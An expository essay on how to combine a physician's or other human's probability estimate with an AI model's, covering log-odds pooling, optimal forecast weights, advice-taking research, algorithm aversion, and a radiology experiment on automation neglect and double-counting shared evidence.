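Chicken-sexers, according to philosophical lore, can tell male chicks from female ones but can't say how. Suppose two of them look at the same chick, and one is 70% confident that it is male and the other 90%. Easwaran and colleagues point out that the two may be responding to different cues without either being able to tell. It isn't clear that it makes sense to ask whether they "share the same evidence". The physician and the model are in much the same position, except that a clinic can collect records of how often they are both right on the same case.

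### Letting past cases set the weights

A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so it is convenient to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, with positive values above it and negative values below. The physician's 60% is 0.41, the model's 70% is 0.85, and the base rate of 20% is −1.39. The Bayesian formula becomes

combined log-odds = physician's log-odds + model's log-odds − base-rate log-odds,

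which is 0.41 + 0.85 + 1.39, or about 2.64, and converts back to 93%.

In this form it's easy to give a report less than full weight. The team starts from the base rate, measures how far each report is from it, and multiplies each difference by a weight. Full weight for both reports gives 93%. If the model keeps full weight, the result is 85% with half weight for the physician and 70% with none. Half weight for each gives 65%, almost the same as the ordinary average. So averaging amounts to assuming that the two reports together count as only one. Easwaran and colleagues use half weights this way for two people who have already talked and now repeat one shared opinion. They leave open whether any simple rule can handle partial overlap in general.

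A clinic with enough past cases can estimate the weights. It needs the physician's number, the model's number and the eventual outcome for each patient, and it fits a logistic regression:

log-odds of illness = *a* + *b* × physician's log-odds + *c* × model's log-odds.

The software picks the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The earlier answers are special cases of the formula. If *b* and *c* are both 1 and *a* is 1.39, the formula is Bayes' rule with separate evidence. If *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1, the clinic is using the model alone.

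Fitting the weights also deals with several problems at once. The physician might get a low weight because their hunches are noisy, because they exaggerate, or because the model's output already reflects the same clues. The clinic doesn't need to know which, so it can use a source that gives no reasons. But it does need outcomes for patients whom both sources have assessed, and the weights may no longer be right when the vendor updates the model or a different physician comes on duty.

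Forecasters often have no such record for a new set of questions. Many of them average the log-odds of several forecasts and then multiply the result by a number above 1, which moves the combined forecast further from 50%. This step, called extremizing, corrects an average that is too close to 50% because each forecaster has different evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, tested a multiplier of √3 on sets of ten forecasts, which improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1085.

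For the physician and the model, the same multiplier gives 75%. But the method treats 50% as neutral, which is a poor choice when only 20% of such patients have the illness. Applying the multiplier to the distance from that 20% base rate gives 89%.

### The best weights when the errors are known

The weights depend on how accurate each side is and how much their errors overlap, which is clearest when both estimate a quantity. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger made this approach standard in economics with *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Suppose the physician and the model each predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and neither is systematically too high or too low. The physician's typical (root-mean-square) error is 2 days and the model's is 1 day.

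Call the typical errors *H* for the human and *M* for the model, and the correlation between their errors *r*. If the human gets weight *w* and the model gets 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the combination is

*w*²*H*² + (1 − *w*)²*M*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rHM*.

The first two terms are each source's own error, reduced by its weight. The third is the penalty for being wrong in the same direction. To find the lowest point of this curve, take its slope with respect to *w* and set it to zero:

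2*wH*² − 2(1 − *w*)*M*² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*rHM* = 0.

Solving for *w* gives the human's best weight:

*w* = (*M*² − *rHM*) ÷ (*H*² + *M*² − 2*rHM*).

With *H* = 2 and *M* = 1, the results are as follows. The model alone has an error of 1.

| Correlation of errors | Human's best weight | Error with the best weight | Error of a 50-50 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
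| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.89 | 1.43 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the physician's estimate is one fifth, and including it cuts the error by 11%. A 50-50 average is worse than ignoring the physician. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the physician's estimate is zero, even though it is far better than a guess. In general, the less accurate source stops being useful in an ordinary average once the correlation reaches the ratio of the smaller error to the larger one, which is ½ here.

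The negative weight in the last row is correct. At a correlation of 0.8, the physician tends to make the same errors as the model, but larger. If the model predicts 10 days and the physician predicts 13, both predictions are probably too high, and the best estimate is 9. I don't expect many hospitals to use a negative weight, and a small error in the estimated correlation could make it harmful.

Equal weights do better when the two sources are closer in accuracy. If their errors are uncorrelated, a 50-50 average beats the model alone as long as the human's error is less than 1.73 times the model's. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3 times. Equal weights also need no past data, while weights fitted to a few dozen cases can be badly off. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) notes that simple averages have performed strongly in the European Central Bank's survey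 of professional forecasters, even though the experts often err in the same direction. Those experts all do the same job, so it's reasonable to weight them equally, but a physician and a model may differ much more.

### Tests on business forecasts and images

*Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared simple statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business situations. Combining the two beat either alone in all five. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. The paper also assessed the equal weighting in its subtitle. Its models were far simpler than today's, so the result is mainly useful as early evidence that intuition can improve a model's forecast.

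Later tests used images, because researchers can collect thousands of human answers and know the correct label for each image. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combined a person's single label with a network's probabilities for every possible label. They used past cases to estimate how often people give each label for each kind of object. They then corrected the network's probabilities for overconfidence and multiplied them by these estimates, assuming that the person's label and the network's output are independent given the true label. In one example, a person labeled a bear "dog". The network's corrected probability for "bear" was 78%, and the combined probability was 74%, so the method still chose "bear".

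For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the formula multiplies the model's odds by the likelihood ratio of the human's verdict. A family doctor's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2.8, so it would raise a model's 10% probability to 24% if the doctor and the model had separate evidence.

On one set of small photographs, people were wrong 4.62% of the time, the network 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. On a harder set with added noise, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. Ten images with known answers were enough to make the combination more accurate than either the people or the network alone, because the method starts with a guess that people are about as accurate as the network was in training, and the ten images only have to adjust that guess.

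The combination needed the network's probabilities because, with only two members, a weighted vote on bare labels always follows the member with more weight and can't do better than that member alone. Kerrigan and colleagues then changed how confident a network was without changing any of its answers. When the network was overconfident, the combination made about as many errors as the network alone, because the person could hardly ever override it. With an underconfident network, the combination did about as well as the person alone. A clinic that puts uncorrected probabilities into a formula may therefore be using only one of its two sources without realising it.

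Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated the correlation instead of assuming conditional independence. They had 145 people classify noisy photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks classified the same images. The correlation between a person's scores and a network's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

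They also proved a condition that closely matches the hospital-stay example. Let *a* measure how strongly a source's scores favour the correct label. More correlation between a person and a network lowers their combined accuracy as long as the correlation is less than the weaker source's *a* divided by the stronger's. With typical errors of 2 days and 1 day, the corresponding ratio is ½, which is exactly the correlation at which the physician's weight reached zero. Above that ratio, more correlation can help, for the same reason that the best weight becomes negative.

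Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual sense, requiring a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Pairs passed this test only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy, and the theory limits how far apart the two can be even when their judgments are uncorrelated. A pair can fail the test and still be more accurate than either of its members, which is what matters to a clinic with one physician and one model.

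The same experiment shows how much each side's confidence improved the combined accuracy. On the noisiest images, the full formula was right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the people's confidence ratings, 70.1% without the networks' probabilities, and 67.4% without either. The networks' probabilities probably helped more because they covered all 16 labels, whereas people rated their confidence only in the label they chose.

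### Tests on expert knowledge and diagnosis

The image networks date from the 2010s, and recognising a bear in a picture has little in common with professional judgment. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a task that calls for expertise. Participants saw two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. Each of 171 neuroscientists judged three of the 100 abstracts and marked their confidence on a slider. Three sizes of Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, did the same task. Each model's choice was the version whose text was more predictable to it, and the difference in predictability served as its confidence.

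The formula was a logistic regression much like the clinic's. Each member contributed one number, positive for one version and negative for the other, and further from zero when the member was more confident. Yáñez and colleagues fitted the weights on 99 abstracts and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every abstract. The models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a neuroscientist improved every team of one, two or three models.

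The benefit of adding a human depended on confidence. The neuroscientists were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low and 82% when it was high, so the formula could give their answers more weight when they were more likely to be right. When the researchers gave every answer the same confidence, adding a human no longer reliably helped. On Steyvers and colleagues' noisiest images, though, removing confidence from this formula made no difference to how well human-machine teams did, which fits poorly with the original study's finding that confidence improved results on the same images.

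These successes come from favourable conditions. The people and networks in the image studies were often similar in accuracy, and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the best available models because a vastly superior one might leave the human nothing to add. If the human's error is 5 times the model's and their errors are uncorrelated, the best-weights formula gives the human less than 4% of the weight, and it gives the human none if the correlation is above 0.2.

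*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest medical test. The researchers had 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians on 2,133 written cases, and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses on each case. Software matched different names for the same disease. The researchers set one weight for all physicians and one for each model, based on accuracy on a separate part of the data. A diagnosis earned points from each list equal to the source's weight if it came first, half the weight if it came second, a third if it came third, and so on.

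Suppose the model has a weight of 1 and the physician 0.8. The model's first choice gets 1 point from the model. A diagnosis that the physician ranks first and the model third gets 0.8 + 0.33 = 1.13 points, so it wins unless the physician also listed the model's first choice. The weaker source's first choice can therefore win without any reasons being given for it, because it also gets points from the model's list.

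Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding a single physician improved all five, though the best model gained the least. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those, usually as their first choice. This means a physician named a correct diagnosis that the model had missed in a tenth to a fifth of all cases.

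Zöller and colleagues think their improvements are probably an upper bound on what real clinics would see, since an editorial team may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out very common ones. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models miss far fewer diagnoses. On the other hand, the physicians again had only written cases and could not see the patients.

### Language models and human forecasts in 2025 and 2026

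Newer evidence comes from forecasting, where language models and people estimate the probability of future events. The human number is often the price in a prediction market, where people bet on an event and the price serves as their collective estimate of its probability. The market is usually more accurate than the model, so here the model's estimate should get weight only if it improves on the market price alone.

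In 2024, Halawi and colleagues found that a blend with a small weight on the model could beat both the model and the human crowd. *ForecastGym* (2026) repeated the test with the average forecast of four language models. These are the Brier scores for the last forecast on each question.

| Weight on the models | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 (market alone) | 0.176 |
| 0.2 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 1 (models alone) | 0.219 |

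The blended forecasts were much more accurate than the models alone but slightly less accurate than the market alone. Because the Brier score uses squared errors, it follows a parabola as the weight changes, so these four figures are enough to locate the best weight on the models, which is slightly below zero. No positive weight would have improved on the market price, probably because traders had already used most of the information in the models' forecasts.

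*AIA Forecaster* reports that its system was less accurate than the market on heavily traded questions, but describes the system's forecasts as diversifying, meaning that they differ from the market's in ways that could make a blend useful. On ForecastBench, a public test, the system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records, so a blend with one of them would call for roughly equal weights. A weight that works for one model and one set of questions can be wrong for another, as Halawi and colleagues' 0.2 was in *ForecastGym*. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the gains from combining partly to low error overlap, so a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the team already has.

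The right weights also depend on which humans supply the number. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of several language models had about twice the market's Brier score. An earlier study found that models matched a human crowd, but that crowd was a panel whose members each answered once, without seeing one another's forecasts. Traders bet repeatedly and react to each other and to the news. A physician with a hunch is more like one member of the panel than like the market, so these results don't justify giving the physician as much weight as the market.

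## Letting the human revise after seeing the model's number

A hospital will most likely give the model's 70% to the physician and let them decide how to use it. The number then serves as advice, and one person makes the decision and is responsible for it. Even if the physician can't explain the decision, the patient and the hospital know whom to ask about it.

This arrangement could also be more accurate than a formula. A formula gives the physician's 60% the same weight every time, but the physician may know that today's 60% comes from a strong sense of alarm and last week's was close to a guess. The physician can also use facts that the formula leaves out, such as Meehl's broken leg. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists performed better when they were given contextual information that the AI lacked, although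 AI predictions didn't help them on average.

The physician doesn't have to weigh the two numbers perfectly for this to work. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* compares three ways to use an adviser's estimate: average it with your own, choose one of the two, or weight them by your impression of who is more able. Even when that impression is partly wrong, weighting beats averaging over a sizeable range of conditions, and it beats choosing by a larger margin. Weighting can still do worse if the person badly misjudges the adviser, so its benefit depends a lot on how people use advice.

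### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists usually study this with a judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The weight of advice is the distance the judge moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

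If the physician moves from 60% to 63% after seeing the model's 70%, the weight of advice is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that the physician adopted it completely. This is the linear average in reverse, since we start with the final estimate and solve for the weight the physician must have used.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser seemed poor, 37% when they had only neutral information about the adviser, and 48% when the adviser seemed good. Starting from 60%, our physician would end up at 63.2%, 63.7% or 64.8%. Participants' age, gender and national culture made no difference to how far they moved.

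Researchers often treat 50% as the sensible weight to give advice, because averaging works well when two sources are about equally accurate. By that standard, people give advice too little weight, a tendency known as egocentric discounting. But a physician and a model may differ greatly in accuracy. In the hospital-stay example, one source has a typical error of 2 days and the other 1 day. This table shows the typical error of the final estimate if their errors are uncorrelated.

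| Weight of advice | Physician's error 2, model's 1 | Physician's error 1, model's 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (physician alone) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 0.37 | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| 0.48 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 1 (model alone) | 1.00 | 2.00 |

When the model is the better source, a physician who moves 37% of the way improves a good deal but still does worse than the model alone. When the physician is the better source, the same 37% produces an estimate slightly better than either. That is roughly the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which they explain by suggesting that capable people are better at judging when to trust the AI. They may be right, but people with no such skill could produce a similar pattern just by giving all advice the same modest weight. (The gain in the right-hand column is fragile. At a weight of 0.37, it disappears once the correlation between the errors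 exceeds about 0.06.)

Weight of advice is also an awkward measure for probabilities. The right answer is 60% (a weight of 0) if the physician has already made full use of the model's data, 70% (a weight of 1) if the model has made full use of the physician's evidence, and 93% (a weight of 3.3) if their evidence is separate. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, treated every weight above 1 as 1, which makes sense for their task of counting objects in a jar. Applied to probabilities, that rule would make a physician who correctly combined two separate warnings look the same as one who copied the model.

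### Why people discount advice

The best-known explanation, from Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), is that people know their own reasons for an opinion but not the adviser's. If they weight each opinion by the support they can see for it, their own will get more weight even when the adviser's reasons are just as good. This fits evidence in Bailey and colleagues' review that people take more advice when they know little about the subject or when the question is hard.

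Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that judges form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. A physician who sees a model make one memorable mistake early on may therefore be slow to trust it again, even if its record is excellent.

The explanation's prediction for a gut estimate is less clear. The physician can't list reasons for either the 60% or the 70%, so perhaps the two numbers should get about equal weight. But the physician still has the feeling of unease and a memory of how the patient looked, and has nothing similar for the model's number. If that feeling works like a reason, the explanation predicts that the physician will still discount the model's number. A direct test would have to compare people who can explain their first estimates with people who can't.

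Some experiments suggest that hidden reasons matter less than the theory implies. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), people in Chennai guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. They could base each guess on two sets of sample draws. When a partner had made one of the sets and the two could talk, participants' guesses responded 54% less to the partner's draws than to their own. When the experimenter told participants exactly what the partner had drawn, their guesses responded 87% less. In another experiment, participants watched the partner draw the balls and still responded 41% less to those draws than to their own.

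In this task the draws are the only evidence, so the partner has no hidden reasons, and something else must be causing at least part of the discounting. An online experiment with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States suggests that effort is the cause. Participants who clicked a button to produce their own draws were 17% to 19% less sensitive to the partner's draws than to their own. When their own draws simply appeared, the gap shrank to 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

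On this account, we should expect a physician who has examined a patient to discount the model's number, since an examination involves much more than clicking a button. This should hold even if they have no idea what they learned from it. They also might not notice that they are discounting the number. In the online experiment, 77% of participants reported treating both sets of draws the same, but those participants were still 15% less sensitive to their partner's draws.

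Another possible cause is anchoring, where people settle on a first number and then adjust it too little. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group knew the food, gave their own estimate, then saw five other people's estimates and could revise. The other group never learned what the food was and had to estimate the calories in "one serving of K" from six other people's estimates.

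The students who didn't know the food were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories against 76 for those who did. The students who knew the food were more confident, and they kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. They had six opinions available, including their own, but did only about as well as the average of two opinions picked at random. Averaging all six would have cut their error to 55 calories.

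If the trouble came from writing down a first number, leaving out that step should fix it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tried this in a second study, and the error of the students who knew the food was 76.0, almost exactly the same as before. Those students had probably formed a silent estimate anyway. So a hospital can't expect to remove the bias by showing physicians the model's number before asking for theirs. (Nor should it hide the patient from the physician. The students' own estimates were no better than the advisers', but a physician may have noticed something that nobody else has.)

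*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people respond too little to AI predictions mainly because they overestimate the precision of their own information, and less because they underestimate the AI. If physicians are similar, showing them how often they are right when they say 60% will help more than advertising the model's accuracy.

A more charitable view is that discounting is sensible caution. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* concedes that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that outside the experiments, trusting too readily can do them serious harm. That's a good reason to be wary of an adviser with an unknown record, but a weaker reason to discount a model whose past estimates the hospital has checked against outcomes.

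### What an average weight can hide

Suppose the model predicts the length of stay exactly right for five patients, while the physician's initial estimate is 4 days off. For another five, the physician's initial estimate is exactly right and the model is 4 days off. A physician who always moves halfway to the model's number will be off by 2 days every time. A physician who adopts the model's number when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong will never be off, and one who does the reverse will be off by 4 days every time. All three have an average weight of advice of 0.5.

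People often choose between their own estimate and the advice instead of blending them, so the average weight they give advice can't show whether they are using it well. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues reanalysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. In their two-stage model, the judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it whole or compromise. A judge who compromises then decides how far to move.

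Judges most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But responses varied widely across studies and people, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised. The typical weight of 37% on advice is therefore partly an average of people who moved substantially toward the advice and people who didn't move. Training physicians to move further might help those who already compromise, but it wouldn't help those who have stopped reading the model's number.

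The gap between the two estimates also matters. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which Schultze and colleagues (2015) asked people to estimate distances between European capitals. People discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate as well as advice that was very far from it. They may discount close advice because it seems to add nothing new, which does little harm when estimating a distance but can be a serious mistake when estimating a probability. If the physician estimates 60%, the model gives 62%, and they have separate evidence, the agreement should raise the probability to about 91%, but the physician might stay at 60%.

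People can adjust their trust sensibly when they know what information the adviser had. Kumar and colleagues had 275 people estimate the number of objects in a jar. Participants then saw an adviser's estimate and the angle from which the adviser had viewed the jar. A view from above is good for counting upright cylinders, for instance, while a side view is better for stacked disks. Participants gave the advice more weight when the adviser had the better view, though still less than they should have.

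A physician who sees only the model's 70% is worse off, because nobody has shown them the model's "view" of the patient. But physicians sometimes find out what happened to a patient, whereas participants in the jar experiment never learned the right answers. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025) reexamined the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis to see whether such feedback lets people learn when to rely on the AI. Physicians who see outcomes within days can reasonably hope to learn this way, but if a cancer appears a year later, the outcome may come too late for them to connect it with their original hunch.

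### When the adviser is an algorithm

All the advice in the jar experiment came from people, but Kumar and colleagues told 75 of the participants that it came from an AI. Those participants gave the advice a weight of 0.46 to 0.49, depending on the objects in the jar, while the 200 who thought the adviser was human gave it 0.38 or 0.39. Both groups discounted the advice, but the AI label reduced the discount.

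That is an example of algorithm appreciation, Logg, Minson and Moore's 2019 name for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises the original 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues as showing that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its advice even when it is more accurate than humans. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that people more readily excuse an equivalent mistake by a human.

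The two findings are compatible because people may at first trust an algorithm more than they trust a stranger, but lose that trust faster when it errs. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* adds that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field, so a result from online volunteers counting disks may not predict how physicians would respond.

Two recent meta-analyses found a small average reluctance toward AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and estimated it at 0.21 standard deviations. They consider it strongly dependent on context, quick to change and often a product of how researchers study it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects from over 119,000 people and found that the reluctance was decreasing.

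In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), coders rated the situation in each of more than 160 studies on how capable the AI seemed and how much the task called for personal treatment. MIT Sloan reports that people preferred the AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task didn't call for personal treatment. Many physicians would presumably accept that a model is good at estimating risk but insist that every patient is different, so diagnosis would fail the second condition.

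The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it but showed no significant preference when they were only rating it. Physicians' praise for a model in a survey may therefore be a poor guide to what they'll do with its 70%. Himmelstein and Budescu similarly found in 2023 that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasts didn't predict whether or how they used them.

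Most of this research measures attitudes or consumer choices, so we can't convert 0.21 standard deviations into a weight of advice. Experiments that measure reliance can find algorithm appreciation. In Fu and Hanaki (2024), *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students judged how much of a fake news article a human had written, and they relied more on advice from ChatGPT or linguistic experts than on advice from other students. People seem to want an adviser who is good at the task, which agrees with Bailey and colleagues' finding that signs of quality were the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight of advice. The danger is that people respond to these signs even when the advice is poor, so confident claims in a vendor's brochure could have the same effect as a real record of accuracy.

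### Giving every case the same weight

People who average their own prediction with the model's can go wrong by using the same weight in every case, whether or not they know something the model doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naïve advice-weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

Suppose the model predicts a hospital stay of 10 days for each of two patients, Ana and Ben, and the physician predicts 14 days for both. For Ana, the physician has only the record that the model used, and has used it less well, so the best prediction is 10. For Ben, the physician also knows that nobody at home can look after him, which isn't in the record, and the best prediction is 14. A physician who always revises halfway toward the model's number will predict 12 for both, giving that number too little weight for Ana and too much for Ben.

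Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this by having participants predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. People did tend toward a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked. This helped participants judge when to depart from its predictions and reduced their error by 25%. In a third experiment, they steered participants away from averaging and had them adjust the algorithm's prediction using only their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

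*Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* recommends the same strategy under the name "divide-and-conquer". The person should leave the model's information entirely to the model and think only about information the model lacks. People in its experiments instead gave their own weight to information the model had already processed, which made their judgments worse.

For our patient, the physician would start from the model's 70% instead of their own 60%. They would then estimate how much their bedside observations that aren't in the record raise the odds of illness. If these observations double the odds, the odds go from 2.33 to 4.67, or a probability of 82%. If they noticed nothing beyond the record, they should stay at 70%, however strongly they had believed in 60%.

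This is much harder with a hunch. A person predicting sales can say that they know about a promotion and the algorithm doesn't. The physician doesn't know whether the unease came from the patient's face or from a lab result they had glanced at earlier, so they can't set aside the part already reflected in the model's number. Telling the physician which inputs the model uses would still help a little, and wouldn't require anyone to explain the 70%. The physician could also record an impression before opening the patient's chart, so that it couldn't come from the lab results. But the impression might still come from the patient's pallor, and if the model's inputs include the low haemoglobin reading, the physician's adjustment would count the same anaemia twice.

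## What professionals did when shown bare probabilities

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray and then sees a model's probability for it can count the same shadow twice, once in their own reading and again through the model's probability. Agarwal and colleagues designed an experiment to find out how professionals combine their own judgment with the model's. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 227 radiologists, who assessed 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system.

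### The radiology experiment

The model, CheXpert, learned from about 224,000 labelled chest X-rays. For each possible finding, such as an airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), it outputs a probability without an explanation. It uses only the image, while radiologists usually also have a clinical history, with the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. A persistent cough, for instance, makes it more likely that a cloudy area is pus from pneumonia.

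Radiologists in the experiment saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with the model's probabilities, or with both. They set a slider to their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Radiologists can often point to what looks wrong on an X-ray, so these weren't all gut estimates, but the researchers didn't ask for reasons and the model gave none. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

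Most of the radiologists (159) saw different patients in each condition, which is enough to measure an average effect but not how a radiologist revises an estimate for a particular patient. Another 33 therefore assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. This wash-out period seems to have worked, because the radiologists' estimates moved toward the model's probability when they saw it in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the model's probabilities and then again with them.

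Scoring the answers was harder, because most of these findings have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history, and counted a finding as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these radiologists, who could all be wrong about the same patient.

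By this standard the model had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. But when the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard instead of the Mount Sinai panel, the model beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

### Where the probabilities helped and harmed

Without the model or the history, the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict (counted as 0 or 1) was 0.226. Showing the model's probabilities increased this distance by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The radiologists did take the model into account, since seeing its probabilities reduced the gap between their estimates and the model's by about 18%. Under other versions of the diagnostic standard, the effect ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a deterioration of 0.019, so none showed a large benefit.

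The clinical history reduced the average distance by 0.009, or 4%. This is some evidence that radiologists can use information the model lacks, but it isn't very strong. The experts who set the standard had read the same histories, so the histories could bring the radiologists' answers closer to the experts' even where the experts were wrong. The improvement was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the clear-cut cases or corrected the radiologists' calibration.

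A formula could have made better use of the same information. A logistic regression that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the model's probability had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone.

The average effect was close to zero because gains on some patients cancelled losses on others. Seeing the model's probability of a finding made radiologists more accurate when it was below 20% but less accurate when it was middling. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there. For example, a radiologist who correctly put the chance at 5% might see the model's 35% and raise their estimate to 10%.

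Extra information would never make a radiologist do worse on average if they used all of it correctly, so the losses show that the radiologists combined the numbers incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes in how they did this.

### Too little weight on the model

The first mistake is automation neglect, which means giving the model's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. To measure it, Agarwal and colleagues used this formula:

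final log-odds = *d* × radiologist's own log-odds + *b* × logarithm of the model's likelihood ratio.

A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists had an estimated *b* of 0.26 and *d* of 0.88, so they gave the model's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own judgment almost full weight.

Suppose our physician does the same with the patient from the running example, and the evidence behind the 60% is separate from the evidence behind the 70%. The model's likelihood ratio is 9.33, and a weight of 0.26 reduces it to 9.33^0.26, or 1.8. The physician's odds rise from 1.5 to 2.7, a probability of 73%. With full weight on the model, the probability would have been 93%.

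Automation neglect wastes information, but it can't make the physician's decisions worse than they were without the model. Suppose the physician orders treatment when the estimated probability is above some threshold. The mistake moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough. If the estimate still crosses the threshold, the correct estimate is even further past it, so the new decision is right given the evidence. If it doesn't cross, the decision stays the same.

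Agarwal and colleagues' proof of this assumes that people give their own evidence exactly full weight, but the estimated weight is 0.88, which is only close. Giving the model too much weight, known as automation bias, can do harm because the estimate may overshoot the threshold.

### Counting shared evidence twice

The other mistake is signal dependence neglect, which means treating the model's number as separate evidence when it partly reflects what the person has already seen. Suppose 15% of patients have an airspace opacity, about the rate in the experiment. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 30%. If the model also gives 30%, based only on the same shadow, the right answer is still 30%.

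Taken alone, though, the model's 30% is evidence of an opacity, because it is twice the base rate. Its likelihood ratio is 2.4, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will multiply their own odds of 0.43 by 2.4 and get a probability of 51%.

The median radiologist in the experiment acted as if a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above 33%. Without the model, this radiologist would correctly not have recommended follow-up, but with it they do. Automation neglect reduces the error but doesn't prevent it here, because a weight of 0.26 on the model still raises the estimate to 35%.

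Signal dependence neglect can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of having an opacity, and 40 of them have one. The model gives a 30% chance to 10 of the 40 patients with an opacity and 30 of the 60 without one. Only 10 of the 40 patients given 30% by the model have an opacity, so for them the radiologist should lower the estimate from 40% to 25%. But because 30% is above the base rate, a radiologist who forgets that the model used the same X-ray will raise the estimate, to 62% with full weight on the model or 46% with a weight of 0.26.

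Agarwal and colleagues checked whether this happened by estimating what the model's number actually added to each radiologist's assessment and comparing that with what it would seem to add if it were separate evidence.

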